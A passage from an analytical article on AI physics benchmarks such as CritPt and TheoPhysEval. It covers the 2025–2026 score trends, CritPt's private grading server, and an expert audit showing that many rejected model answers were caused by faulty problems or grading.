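- an axion speed of one thousandth of the speed of light;
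- two axion masses, 25 eV and 15 eV.

The agent must give two rates in eV, in a fixed order. The two axion masses lie on either side of 16.6 eV, which makes the pair a good test of understanding. Almost all of a slow axion's energy is in its mass, so the lighter one has too little energy for the solid to absorb.

This makes grading simple but narrows what the problem tests. The original question covered both fast and slow axions, while the numerical version covers only slow ones. A single set of values can also hide a mistake. At this speed the relativistic factor 1/√(1 − v²) is 1.0000005, so a formula that omitted it would give practically the same number.

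Even a numerical answer can depend on conventions that the prompt leaves open. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the agents' answers found two prompts that did not fully specify their conventions. Chandra and colleagues changed the grading key to accept every convention they had seen in the runs. This was fair to the five agents they tested, but a later agent could still lose credit for using another reasonable convention. The researchers list undetected ambiguities of this kind as a possible source of error for anyone repeating the test.

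### CritPt's private grading server

CritPt keeps its reference solutions on a private server. A developer uses public scripts to run a model on all 70 challenges, then submits the resulting Python code. The server grades the code and returns only the share of challenges solved. It accepts only complete sets of answers, and each account can submit up to ten sets a day. Both rules make it harder to find an answer by trial and error.

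Artificial Analysis still uses this server, which Zhu's team maintains, for its leaderboard on the original CritPt. Access to the grader for the revised set, CritPt v2, is more restricted. According to Artificial Analysis' *API Documentation (Free API)*, only approved laboratories and researchers can use it, free of charge. It returns the average accuracy, the number and share of submissions that timed out, and the number that failed because of a grading error, but no figures for individual challenges.

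This arrangement keeps the answers out of training data while still letting developers test their own models under the same rules. However, outsiders cannot see which answers the server rejected, or why. If the server made a mistake like the one in the rope problem, they would see only a slightly lower total.

Ansari and colleagues ran into this when they examined CritPt. Without the official solutions, their physicists had to solve 56 of the challenges themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against those solutions before any problem statements were corrected, compared with 32.3% on the leaderboard. They attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation and suspect grader errors like those they had found in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. But the tools, the answer key and the set of challenges also differed, so the totals alone do not show how much of the gap comes from correct answers that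 the server rejected.

Keeping the solutions private is sensible, but hiding the result for each challenge adds little protection. When the answer is a long formula or a number with many digits, learning whether a model got it right reveals almost nothing about it. The few challenges made up of yes-or-no questions are an exception, because they have few possible answers. For the others, the CritPt team could publish which challenges each model solved, along with the rejected answers, so that physicists could check those answers without seeing the key.

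## How scores on physics benchmarks rose from 2025 to late 2026

The best published score on the original CritPt rose from 4.0% in September 2025 to 30% in March 2026. It rose by less than six points over the next eight months. Models did much better on other physics tests in 2026, including a corrected version of CritPt, so the slowdown on the original needs an explanation.

The table lists the main published scores. Words in brackets are effort settings, with "xhigh" lying between High and Max.

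| Benchmark | Date | Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt | September 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | no tools | 4.0%, later 5.7% |
| | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | no tools | 9.1% |
| | early March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | no tools | 17.7% |
| | 8 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (xhigh) | version with extra computing | 30% |
| | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | version with extra computing | 30.6% |
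| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | no tools | 32.3% |
| | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | no tools | 35.7% |
| CritPt v2 | October 2026 | each of seven frontier models | corrected problems, code | at least 43% |
| CMT-Benchmark | October 2025 | GPT-5 | original problems | 30% |
| | 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | original problems | 61% |
| TheoPhysEval | September 2026 | leading models | unfinished problem set | about 60% |
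| | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | finished set, first answer key | nearly 90% |
| | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | finished set, checked answer key | 98% |
| GPQA Diamond | late 2023 | GPT-4 | four answer options | about 39% |
| | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | four answer options | 91.9% |
| | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | four answer options | 92.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | early 2025 | o1 | full exam | 8.0% |
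| | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | mode with extra computing | 41.0% |
| | May 2026 | best models | leaderboard range | 25–45% |

### From 4% to 30% in six months

CritPt has 70 challenges with five attempts each, so one correct answer out of 350 is worth about 0.3 percentage points. In the first version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues reported 4.0% for GPT-5 at high effort, or 14 correct answers. A later version gives 5.7%, or 20 correct answers, for the same model at the same setting. The six extra answers must come from new runs or from changes to the problems or the grading. The best score has since grown about ninefold from the first figure, or about sixfold from the second.

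Artificial Analysis published its first CritPt results in November 2025. The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 9.1% (32 correct answers) and GPT-5.1 at high effort came second with 4.9% (17). GPT-5.1's score lies between the two figures for the older GPT-5, so OpenAI's models had made little visible progress on these problems that autumn. Gemini used 10% fewer tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so longer reasoning does not explain its lead.

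By early March 2026 the top score was 17.7% (62 answers), from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 12.6%, according to the website glia.ca. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, according to Artificial Analysis, but its result was still pending. On 8 March Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared a score of 30% (105 answers) for GPT-5.4 Pro at xhigh effort, Blockchain News reported. The top reported score had risen about 12 percentage points in a few days, nearly half of the total rise from 4% to 30%.

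The jump in March combines two changes, because GPT-5.4 Pro was a newer model and also used more computing on each question than OpenAI's standard models do. The two Gemini models make a cleaner comparison, since they belong to the same product line and neither had tools. The score still almost doubled in under four months.

Scores can rise so fast partly because the problems are long. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) describes CritPt problems as long chains of reasoning in which one wrong sign or missed boundary condition ruins the result. Suppose a derivation has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It reaches the correct answer in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its attempts. If the model halves its error rate to 5% per step, it succeeds in about 36%.

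The score has tripled, although the model already got most steps right. On a five-step problem, the same improvement raises the score only from 59% to 77%. Real derivations are less uniform, and a good solver catches some of its own mistakes. Even so, scores on a test made of long problems can stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply without any sudden change in the models.

### Eight months of small gains

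In May 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro led the CritPt leaderboard with 30.6%, or 107 correct answers, two more than GPT-5.4 Pro in March. CritPt was then one of the hardest tests in use for language models. By comparison, Hugging Face put the leading models' scores on coding benchmarks at 70–90%.

Most models were far behind the leader. Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash scored 8.6% and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 8.0%, both a little below the record from November. Hugging Face's own entry, a harness that divides a problem among nine agent roles, reached 31.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This was the highest score at the time, but it is not directly comparable to the scores of models working alone.

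GPT-5.6 Sol raised the best unaided score to 32.3%, or 113 correct answers. By 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had listed the model in its overall index, which included CritPt. GPT-5.6 Sol is not a Pro version, so comparing it with GPT-5.5 Pro may understate the progress between the two generations.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. It scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but no higher on CritPt (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gain must have come from the other tests, which made up 90% of the index.

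In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 held the top three places on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with 35.7% at xhigh effort, 35.4% at Max and 32.9% at High. The top two scores differ by one answer out of 350.

The leaderboard labels these entries "Default Fallback". When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 on office tasks, some requests on 2% of the tasks went to a second model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. If 5% of the CritPt answers came from a fallback model, that would be 17 or 18 answers, nearly the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The actual share on physics problems could be quite different.

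The best score grew by 91 answers in the six months to March and by 20 in the next eight. A change in procedure is unlikely to explain the slowdown, because Artificial Analysis still uses the same 70 problems and authors' server, without an agent harness.

The models may have stopped improving at this kind of work, or the challenges they had not yet solved may be much harder than the rest. In the 20-step example, halving the error rate again, to 2.5% per step, would raise the score from 36% to 60%. If error rates kept falling after March, scores on a test of long derivations should have risen noticeably, unless the remaining challenges required something other than accuracy.

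A low ceiling on attainable scores would produce the same curve. If faulty problems or faulty grading meant that correct answers could earn credit on only 40% of the challenges, a perfect solver would score 40%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 30% would then be three quarters of the maximum and Fable 5.2's 35.7% nearly nine tenths, so the leaderboard would flatten however good the models became. Ansari and colleagues measured 87.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on corrected challenges, which favours this explanation, although the model also had tools in that test.

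### General science tests over the same months

Scores on GPQA Diamond were already near the maximum when CritPt scores began to climb. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It includes only questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis reports an accuracy of 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts who could search the web.

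When GPQA appeared in late 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 39%, against 25% for random guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% in November 2025, according to AI News Today's *Google Releases Gemini 3* (2025), and GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% in March 2026, according to glia.ca. The two scores differ by about two questions. Over the same four months, the best CritPt score more than tripled, so someone following only GPQA Diamond would have thought models had hardly improved at science.

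Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started much lower, with o1 at 8.0% in early 2025. The Decoder reported that by November Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37.5% and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing on each question, had reached 41.0%. In May 2026 Hugging Face put the best models between 25% and 45%. The top of that range is four points above Deep Think's score, so most of the published rise on this exam came before the rise on CritPt.

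The starting score is not a fair baseline, however, because o1 was one of six models used to screen out easy questions from the exam. Artificial Analysis discourages comparing those six with models that weren't used in the screening. The later scores also come from slightly different tests. Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 of the 2,500 questions that have no images, and in August 2026 it replaced its AI judge, GPT-4o, with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna.

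On the physics questions alone, GPT-5.6 Sol's uncorrected 47.3% is slightly above the top of the May range for the whole exam.

Artificial Analysis replaced all three science tests in its index during 2026. It had added CritPt only in January, in an overhaul that VentureBeat attributed to older tests becoming obsolete almost as fast as models improved. It dropped GPQA Diamond in September and replaced the full Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond in October. Half of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 include an image. Models that cannot read images must answer those from the text alone, so their scores on the old and new exams are not comparable.

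### CMT-Benchmark and TheoPhysEval

GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both tested on CMT-Benchmark, another set of research-level problems. Pan and colleagues reported a score of 30% for GPT-5 in October 2025, or 15 of the 50 problems. Ansari and colleagues measured 61% for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, before they corrected any of the problems. GPT-5's score is a fairer starting point here than on Humanity's Last Exam because the problem writers did not screen out problems that GPT-5 could solve.

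On CritPt, GPT-5 scored 5.7% (in the later version of the paper) and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%. That gain of about 27 percentage points is similar to the 31-point gain on CMT-Benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's 61% on CMT-Benchmark is evidence that it was much better at condensed matter theory than GPT-5, but two scores are not enough to tell when the improvement happened. Models may have made most of their progress on CMT-Benchmark by March 2026, as they did on CritPt, so the 61% is not evidence that scores were still climbing that summer.

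At a colloquium in September, Raju presented preliminary results from TheoPhysEval in which leading models solved about 60% of the problems. On the finished set of 50 problems, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%. Each correct answer followed a single prompt and cost less than $3 in computing on average, according to Kagan-Kans.

Raju's team had not finished collecting problems in September, so the set changed between the two scores. This would raise the score on its own if the later problems were easier. Suppose the September set had m problems, all of which stayed in the final 50 unchanged. If the models improved on none of them and solved every new one, the final score would be

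$$\frac{0.6m+(50-m)}{50}=1-\frac{0.4m}{50}.$$

For m = 30 this comes to 76%. It reaches 88%, or 44 of 50 problems, only if m is 15 or less, so new problems alone could explain the rise only if the preliminary set was very small. If the set was larger, either the later model was better at the old problems or the authors had improved the wording or answers of those problems in the meantime.

Correcting faulty solutions in the answer key raised the score by about ten more points, to 49 out of 50, or 98%, with no change in the model's answers. The models that Raju reported on in September may have lost credit because of the same faulty solutions. If so, their 60% was too low, and the real improvement was smaller than the 38-point rise from 60% to 98%. Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who had contributed one of the faulty solutions, told Kagan-Kans that he now has GPT-6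 Astra check one of his old papers each day.

TheoPhysEval is therefore moderate evidence that models were still getting better at physics while their CritPt scores barely moved. Its rules were also looser, since the agents could look up papers and run code. The 98% score is more informative than the trend, because a model that can solve 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations would be expected to solve more than a third of CritPt's problems.

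### CritPt v2 and its hard subset

The CritPt team and other physicists have since reviewed the 70 challenges and corrected errors, typos and problem statements that left out necessary information. Artificial Analysis tests models as agents on this second version. A model has up to 50 turns on an isolated computer with Python and standard scientific libraries but no internet access, and it submits a derivation along with its answer. As before, each model gets five attempts and the team's server grades them. A model scores zero on a challenge if it runs out of turns without submitting anything, or if a provider's safety filter blocks the problem.

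When CritPt v2 launched, seven frontier models had solved the same 30 challenges on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis removed these and kept the other 40 as a private Hard Subset. In October 2026, it replaced the original CritPt in its index with this subset, keeping the same 10% weight.

Because of this selection, each of the seven models would have scored at least 30/70, or 43%, on the full set, even if it had failed every attempt at the other 40 challenges. That minimum is higher than any model's score on the original CritPt.

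A score on the Hard Subset will look much lower than a score on all 70 challenges. If h is a model's score on the subset and it still solves the other 30 every time, its score on the full set is

$$S=\frac{30+40h}{70}.$$

A model that scored 25% on the subset would score 57% on the full set, and one that scored 50% would score 71%. Someone who added a Hard Subset score to the original CritPt series could easily mistake the change of test for another stall, or even a decline.

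The Hard Subset is also less hard than its name suggests. Seven models each attempted every challenge five times, and a challenge stayed in the subset if even one of those 35 answers was wrong. If every model solved a certain kind of challenge 95% of the time, the chance of all 35 answers being correct would be 0.95³⁵, or about 17%, so about five out of six such challenges would stay in. The subset's 40 challenges are therefore likely to range from ones that no model can solve to ones that almost every model gets right almost every time.

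In November 2026 Artificial Analysis adopted grading improvements from the CritPt authors and regraded every model on version 2, so a model's October score may differ from its current one. Version 2 changed the problem statements, the tools and the grading, so the minimum of 43% cannot be used to work out how much each of these had lowered scores on the original.

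## What physicists found when they re-graded the benchmarks

A physicist has to compare the problem, the reference solution and the model's answer to find out why the model lost credit. Ansari and colleagues did this for six benchmarks in September 2026. On four of them, they attributed only 12 of 250 rejected answers to model errors. After they corrected the problems and the grading, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87% to 95% on five of the benchmarks and 79% on the sixth.

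The project began because physicists who used AI models in their own work reported good results, yet GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to fail about half of HLE-Physics and two thirds of CritPt. Sous, who co-wrote the audit, said in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that the low scores had seemed plausible on the surface, because the hardest part of physics is often deciding which calculation matters, and a model could be excellent at mathematics and still do badly.

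### Who reviewed the problems

The team came mainly from Yale and the trading firm Jump Trading. Thirty-nine researchers, many of them doctoral students, reviewed problems in their own subfields, and 12 physics advisers at Yale guided the work.

On UGPhysics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and HLE-Physics, the physicists reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, and dropped the flawed ones. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they also reviewed questions the model had solved, and repaired flawed questions where they could.

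To collect failures on the first four benchmarks, the team ran GPT-5.6 Sol at High effort on the 202 HLE-Physics questions without images and 100 from each of the other three benchmarks, 502 in total. PHYBench has 500 problems, but only 100 have public solutions, and the team asked for the rest but did not receive them. The model had up to five attempts at each HLE-Physics and PHYBench question and one attempt at each of the others. The original graders accepted an answer to 252 questions and rejected every answer to the other 250.

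Doctoral students then reviewed those 250 questions. For each one, they saw the question, the reference solution, one rejected response and a preliminary review written by an AI model. Two people independently reviewed each of 196 questions, and each of the remaining 54 had one reviewer.

CMT-Benchmark and CritPt had one reviewer per problem. Reviewers outlined their own approach before looking at any reference solution, then checked the problem statement, the derivation and the final answer. For CritPt, whose solutions are private, the team found experts to solve and review 56 of the 70 challenges.

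### Three labels for a rejected answer

Each case received one of three labels:

- **Benchmark error:** the problem statement or the reference solution is defective.
- **Grader error:** the problem and the reference solution are sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grader rejected it.
- **Model error:** the problem and the reference solution are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.

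Reviewers counted a missing assumption as a benchmark error only if the answer depended on it and a solver could not infer which assumption the author intended. They labelled a defective question a benchmark error regardless of how the model had answered.

| Benchmark | Rejected questions | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
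| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| All four | 250 | 12 | 95 | 143 |

Grader errors, such as the rejected rope-tension answer, are the main problem on the two benchmarks with purely rule-based grading. On the other two, most of the problems are in the questions and their answer keys.

Some defects are obvious. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but gives no distance, speed or timing data. GPT-5.6 Sol answered that the time could not be determined, but the answer key listed 33 nanoseconds.

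One UGPhysics question involves a particle on a spring with friction. At one strength of friction, known as critical damping, the particle settles as fast as it can without overshooting. The question asks whether a particle with less friction could ever return to its equilibrium position sooner. The model correctly answered yes, but the answer key was no. A critically damped particle released from rest approaches the equilibrium position without ever reaching it, while a particle with less friction passes through that position after a finite time. The author may have meant "return without overshooting", but the question did not include that condition.

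In one HLE-Physics question, an observer sees four stars with equal angles between every pair. A second, moving observer sees an angle of 90° between stars 1 and 2, and 135° between star 3 and each of them. The solver must find the ratio of 1 − cos θ₁₄ to 1 − cos θ₃₄, where θᵢⱼ is the angle the second observer sees between stars i and j.

For two light rays with energies Eᵢ and Eⱼ, relativity makes EᵢEⱼ(1 − cos θᵢⱼ) the same for all observers. The energies cancel in the combination

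$$\frac{(1-\cos\theta_{14})(1-\cos\theta_{23})}{(1-\cos\theta_{34})(1-\cos\theta_{12})},$$

so both observers must find the same value for it. The first observer sees equal angles and gets 1. Setting the combination to 1 for the second observer gives

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}}=\frac{1-\cos 90^\circ}{1-\cos 135^\circ}=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt2/2}=2-\sqrt2\approx 0.59.$$

This was GPT-5.6 Sol's answer. The reference solution was −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. According to the reviewer, the author had derived the correct expression and then made an arithmetic mistake in the last line.

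Reviewers found defects in 30 of 50 CMT-Benchmark problems and 21 of 56 CritPt problems. They also found two model errors on CMT-Benchmark and five on CritPt. They could not count grader errors on either benchmark because they had no record of how the original graders had judged each answer.

### An unstated convention in the Kitaev honeycomb model

CritPt's challenge 44 is based on a magnetic model that the physicist Alexei Kitaev solved exactly. Spins sit at the corners of a honeycomb, and each is joined to its three neighbours by one x bond, one y bond and one z bond. Two spins joined by an x bond interact only through their x components, and y and z bonds work the same way.

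The challenge uses a small honeycomb of 3 × 2 unit cells whose opposite edges are joined, which makes 12 spins and 18 bonds. All three coupling strengths are 1. A solver must give the number of ground states (states of lowest energy), how many of them are flux-free, and the ground-state energy to three decimal places. A state is flux-free if a certain product of spin components equals +1 on every hexagon.

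The original statement did not write out the Hamiltonian, the formula for the energy. It therefore left open whether the spins were Pauli matrices σ or spin operators S = σ/2. Each bond involves a product of two of them, so

$$H_{\text{spin}}=-\sum_{\text{bonds}} S_i^{\alpha}S_j^{\alpha}=-\frac14\sum_{\text{bonds}}\sigma_i^{\alpha}\sigma_j^{\alpha}=\frac14\,H_{\text{Pauli}},$$

where α is x, y or z according to the type of bond. Dividing the Hamiltonian by four changes every energy by that factor but leaves the states as they were. On an infinite honeycomb, for example, the lowest energy per unit cell is about −1.575 with Pauli matrices and −0.394 with spin operators.

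Two careful solvers could therefore agree on both ground-state counts but report different energies, and one of them would get no credit. The reviewer fixed the problem statement by adding the Hamiltonian in terms of Pauli matrices and left the questions unchanged.

The repair seems justified because work on real magnetic materials since Kitaev's paper often uses spin operators. But the paper itself uses Pauli matrices, so an expert might object that they are the natural default, and other reviewers might reasonably have kept the original wording.

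Some repairs also changed the answer key. One CMT-Benchmark question, for example, lists four statements about the quantum Ising model, in which neighbouring spins tend to line up while a field of strength h disrupts this alignment. A second field, of strength g, favours one direction. The original key marked (a) and (c) as correct, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose (a) and (b).

Statement (b) is that the spins go through a symmetry-breaking transition at some finite h. This is true if g is zero, but the question did not fix g. Statement (c) is that the correlation between distant spins decays exponentially at h = 10 and g = 1. The second field gives all the spins a common average direction, so only the part of the correlation left after subtracting that average decays this way. The repaired question specifies a one-dimensional chain, sets g to zero in (b) and uses the subtracted correlation in (c).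 All three statements are then correct, and the model chose all three.

### Scores before and after correction

To get the corrected scores, Ansari and colleagues reran the models on the retained and repaired questions. They used the same AI judge procedure, adapted from Humanity's Last Exam, for all six benchmarks. The scores below are mean@4 percentages, except for the CritPt scores before correction, which are the leaderboard's mean@5.

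| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
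| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had scored lower on olympiad problems than on research-level ones, but this odd result disappeared after correction. The grader was mostly responsible for the model's 26.5% on PHYBench. Correction also moved GPT-5.6 Sol from last to first among the three models on that benchmark, although their corrected scores were within three points of one another.

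Larger differences remain on the three benchmarks that experts wrote from scratch. Gemini 3.1 Pro trails GPT-5.6 Sol by 33 points on CritPt and 14 on HLE-Physics. Gemini had no tools in any of these tests, while the other two models could use tools on these three, so the gaps are not purely differences in physics ability.

GPT-5.6 Sol's pass@4 is above 90% on all six corrected sets. The physicists who ran the audit do not take this as proof that the model can do research, because similar agents solved none of the open physics problems they tried.

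### How much of the rise comes from dropping questions

A model's score rises when a question it failed is dropped, even if no more of its answers are accepted. Converting GPT-5.6 Sol's percentages back into counts of accepted answers shows where this happened.

| Benchmark | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 106 of 400 | 314 of 348 |
| PRISM-Physics | 52 of 400 | 280 of 296 |
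| UGPhysics | 332 of 400 | 302 of 328 |
| HLE-Physics | 382 of 808 | 365 of 464 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 122 of 200 | 171 of 196 |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the new grader accepted far more answers, so most of the rise in scores came from correcting grading errors. On HLE-Physics, the model had slightly fewer accepted answers after correction, and its score rose from 47% to 79% entirely because the number of questions fell.

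The HLE-Physics result is also partly circular. Of the 116 retained questions, 104 were included because GPT-5.6 Sol had already given an accepted answer in the run used to choose questions for review, so a pass@4 of about 90% was almost certain. The selection also favours GPT-5.6 Sol over other models, whose failures did not affect which questions were chosen. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass@4 lead over Fable 5 grew from 2.5 points before correction to 7.8 points afterwards.

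Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores cover different sets of questions. They reply that the model often solved the excluded questions and lost credit only because the answer key was wrong, so the excluded questions were not simply the ones it could not do.

CMT-Benchmark's reviewers repaired 29 flawed problems and excluded only one. With four attempts per problem, the 20 problems that needed no repair can account for at most 80 of the 171 accepted answers on the corrected set. At least 91 must therefore come from the 116 attempts at repaired problems, a success rate of 78% or more. The same AI judge graded both versions, so a change of grader cannot explain the higher score on the corrected one. Given this result, the model would probably have solved many of the flawed HLE-Physics questions if reviewers had repaired those too.

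Reviewing only rejected answers also meant that reviewers could not find wrong answers the graders had accepted, whether from lucky guesses, lenient judging or an answer key with the same mistake as the model. They could not find flawed questions whose answers were accepted either. The authors say they limited the review to save experts' time. This objection does not apply to CMT-Benchmark or CritPt, where reviewers examined every question in the chosen set.

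### Disagreements between reviewers and help from AI

The two reviewers chose different labels for 56 of the 196 questions that both had examined, or 29%. A third review settled each case.

In 34 of the 56 disputes, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader. These disputes affect whether a question stays in the set, but neither reviewer thought the model was wrong. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model. If all 22 were model errors, the total would rise from 12 to at most 34 of the 250 rejected questions, or 14%. The finding that most rejections were not the model's fault therefore does not depend on the outcome of the third review.

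The corrected score on HLE-Physics depends more on how disputed questions are handled. Reviewers disagreed about whether the benchmark or the model was wrong on 13 questions. If all 13 were restored and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at them, its score would be 71% (365 accepted answers out of 516) instead of 79%.

Agreement between reviewers is also weaker evidence than it looks because both had read an AI-written preliminary review and might repeat any persuasive mistake in it. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, reviewers could also use AI tools while checking or solving problems. Ansari and colleagues reply that reviewers had to verify their results independently and take full responsibility for them, and that the project team reviewed their submissions. These safeguards are reasonable, but they do not measure how often reviewers accepted a wrong AI suggestion.

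### What explains the gap on CritPt

The repairs explain little of CritPt's rise from 32.3% to 87.5%, since GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 82.6% with the original wording. The challenges that nobody reviewed are too few to explain the rest. The remaining possible explanations are the tools, the grading and the answer key.

Ansari and colleagues tested six models on the corrected set, including three open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Two of the six had no tools.

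| Model | Tools in the corrected test | Leaderboard | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | yes | 28.6% | 78.2% |
| Kimi K3 | yes | 23.4% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 17.7% | 54.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | yes | 15.4% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | no | 5.4% | 28.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score tripled even though it had no tools in either test. If it had failed every challenge left out of the corrected set, it would still have scored 42% on all 70 challenges, more than twice its leaderboard score. Tools may have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but something else must explain Gemini's gain and most likely much of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

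Either the official server was rejecting many correct answers or the Yale team was accepting many wrong ones. A reviewer who relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to solve a challenge could have copied its mistake into the new answer key, and the model would then have received credit for repeating it. This would have to have happened on about 30 of the 54 challenges to explain the whole gap. Fable 5, which a different company trained, matched the same key in 78% of its attempts, so it would also have had to make most of the same mistakes. Two models are very unlikely to agree on that many wrong answers when the challenges were designed to have answers that are hard to guess.

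The corrected scores range from 28% to 88% and rank the six models in the same order as the leaderboard, so the judge was not accepting every answer. For five of the six, the leaderboard score is between 32% and 38% of the corrected score, as expected if the original test could give credit on only about a third of its challenges. A few errors in the Yale team's key or grading could still have raised the scores by several points, so the 87.5% is less certain than the conclusion that 32.3% was far too low.

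### Corrections by other teams

Anthropic had already commissioned its own corrections to CritPt. The *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes an internal version called CritPt-Corrected. Experts rewrote 31 problem statements that were ambiguous or incomplete or contained typos. Anthropic then ran its models 16 times on each problem, with tools and at maximum effort, and used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Fable 5.1 scored 88.4%, according to Ansari and colleagues.

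That is very close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 87.5%, although the models, the experts and the corrected problems differ. The two groups also found defects at similar rates. Anthropic's experts corrected 31 of 71 statements (44%), and the Yale reviewers found defects in 21 of 56 challenges (38%). But Anthropic tested its own model and used its own model as the judge, and neither group used CritPt's official grader. If AI judges are too lenient with physics answers, both scores could be too high.

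CritPt v2 partly resolves this doubt because the benchmark's authors own its grading server, and they fixed much the same faults that Anthropic's experts had corrected. They had more reason than anyone to defend the original wording, so the fact that they changed it is good evidence that the defects were real. Seven models scored at least 43% on v2, higher than any model scored on the original, but some of the improvement may be because Artificial Analysis let them run code on v2.

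High rates of defects are common in difficult benchmarks, even those that experts wrote from scratch:

| Benchmark | Share of problems with reported defects |
|---|---|
| CMT-Benchmark | 60% |
| CritPt | 38% (Yale), 44% (Anthropic) |
| HLE-Physics | at least 43% |
| FrontierMath | 42% |

The last figure, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, is for FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. It is the share of those problems that had errors before a major update in June 2026. CMT-Benchmark has the highest error rate, which fits its adversarial selection, a method that favours problems with wrong answer keys.

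Ansari and colleagues also cite two 2026 revisions of other science benchmarks, HLE-Verified by Zhai and colleagues and SciCode-Verified by Hu and colleagues. Scores on both rose substantially after experts corrected the problems. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong, so the exam's defects extend beyond physics.

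### The answers that GPT-6 Astra disputed

The AI agents being tested gave the first sign that reference solutions in TheoPhysEval were wrong. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes an account by Raju, who helped lead the project. In the first round of grading, GPT-6 Astra scored in the late eighties, with Claude Opus 5.5 close behind. Kagan-Kans reports that Raju's team then gave Astra the experts' solutions and asked it to find its own mistakes.

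In its replies, Astra defended its original answers and pointed to errors in the experts' solutions. Raju's team took these objections back to the experts. In several cases, the experts found subtle mistakes deep in their calculations and revised their answers, and Astra's score rose to 49 out of 50. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so about five answers must have changed in Astra's favour.

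A model's objection to a solution is weak evidence of an error, because models can often produce plausible objections even to correct solutions they have seen. Here, the people who wrote the disputed solutions checked the objections and concluded that their own solutions were wrong. That makes these corrections more convincing than if an outside reviewer had made them.

The experts used Astra's answers to decide where to look, but settled each case by redoing the calculations themselves. Tabarrok therefore goes a little too far when he concludes that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts.

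The check was one-sided because nobody had the same reason to re-examine a solution that matched Astra's answer. The same was true of the four benchmarks where the Yale team reviewed only failures. Two independent calculations are unlikely to produce the same wrong number with several digits, but Chandra and colleagues say some contributors used AI tools to solve their problems, so not all the calculations were fully independent.

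Reviewers can still find faulty problems efficiently by looking at where a strong model disagrees with the answer key. On HLE-Physics, they found defects in 86 of the 98 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol never got right. A benchmark team with little expert time could review such questions first, then check a random sample of the accepted answers to estimate how many errors it had missed.

### What the model still got wrong

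After all the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol still had fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of the 462 remaining questions, 19 of them from HLE-Physics. Ansari and colleagues describe three recurring kinds of mistake.

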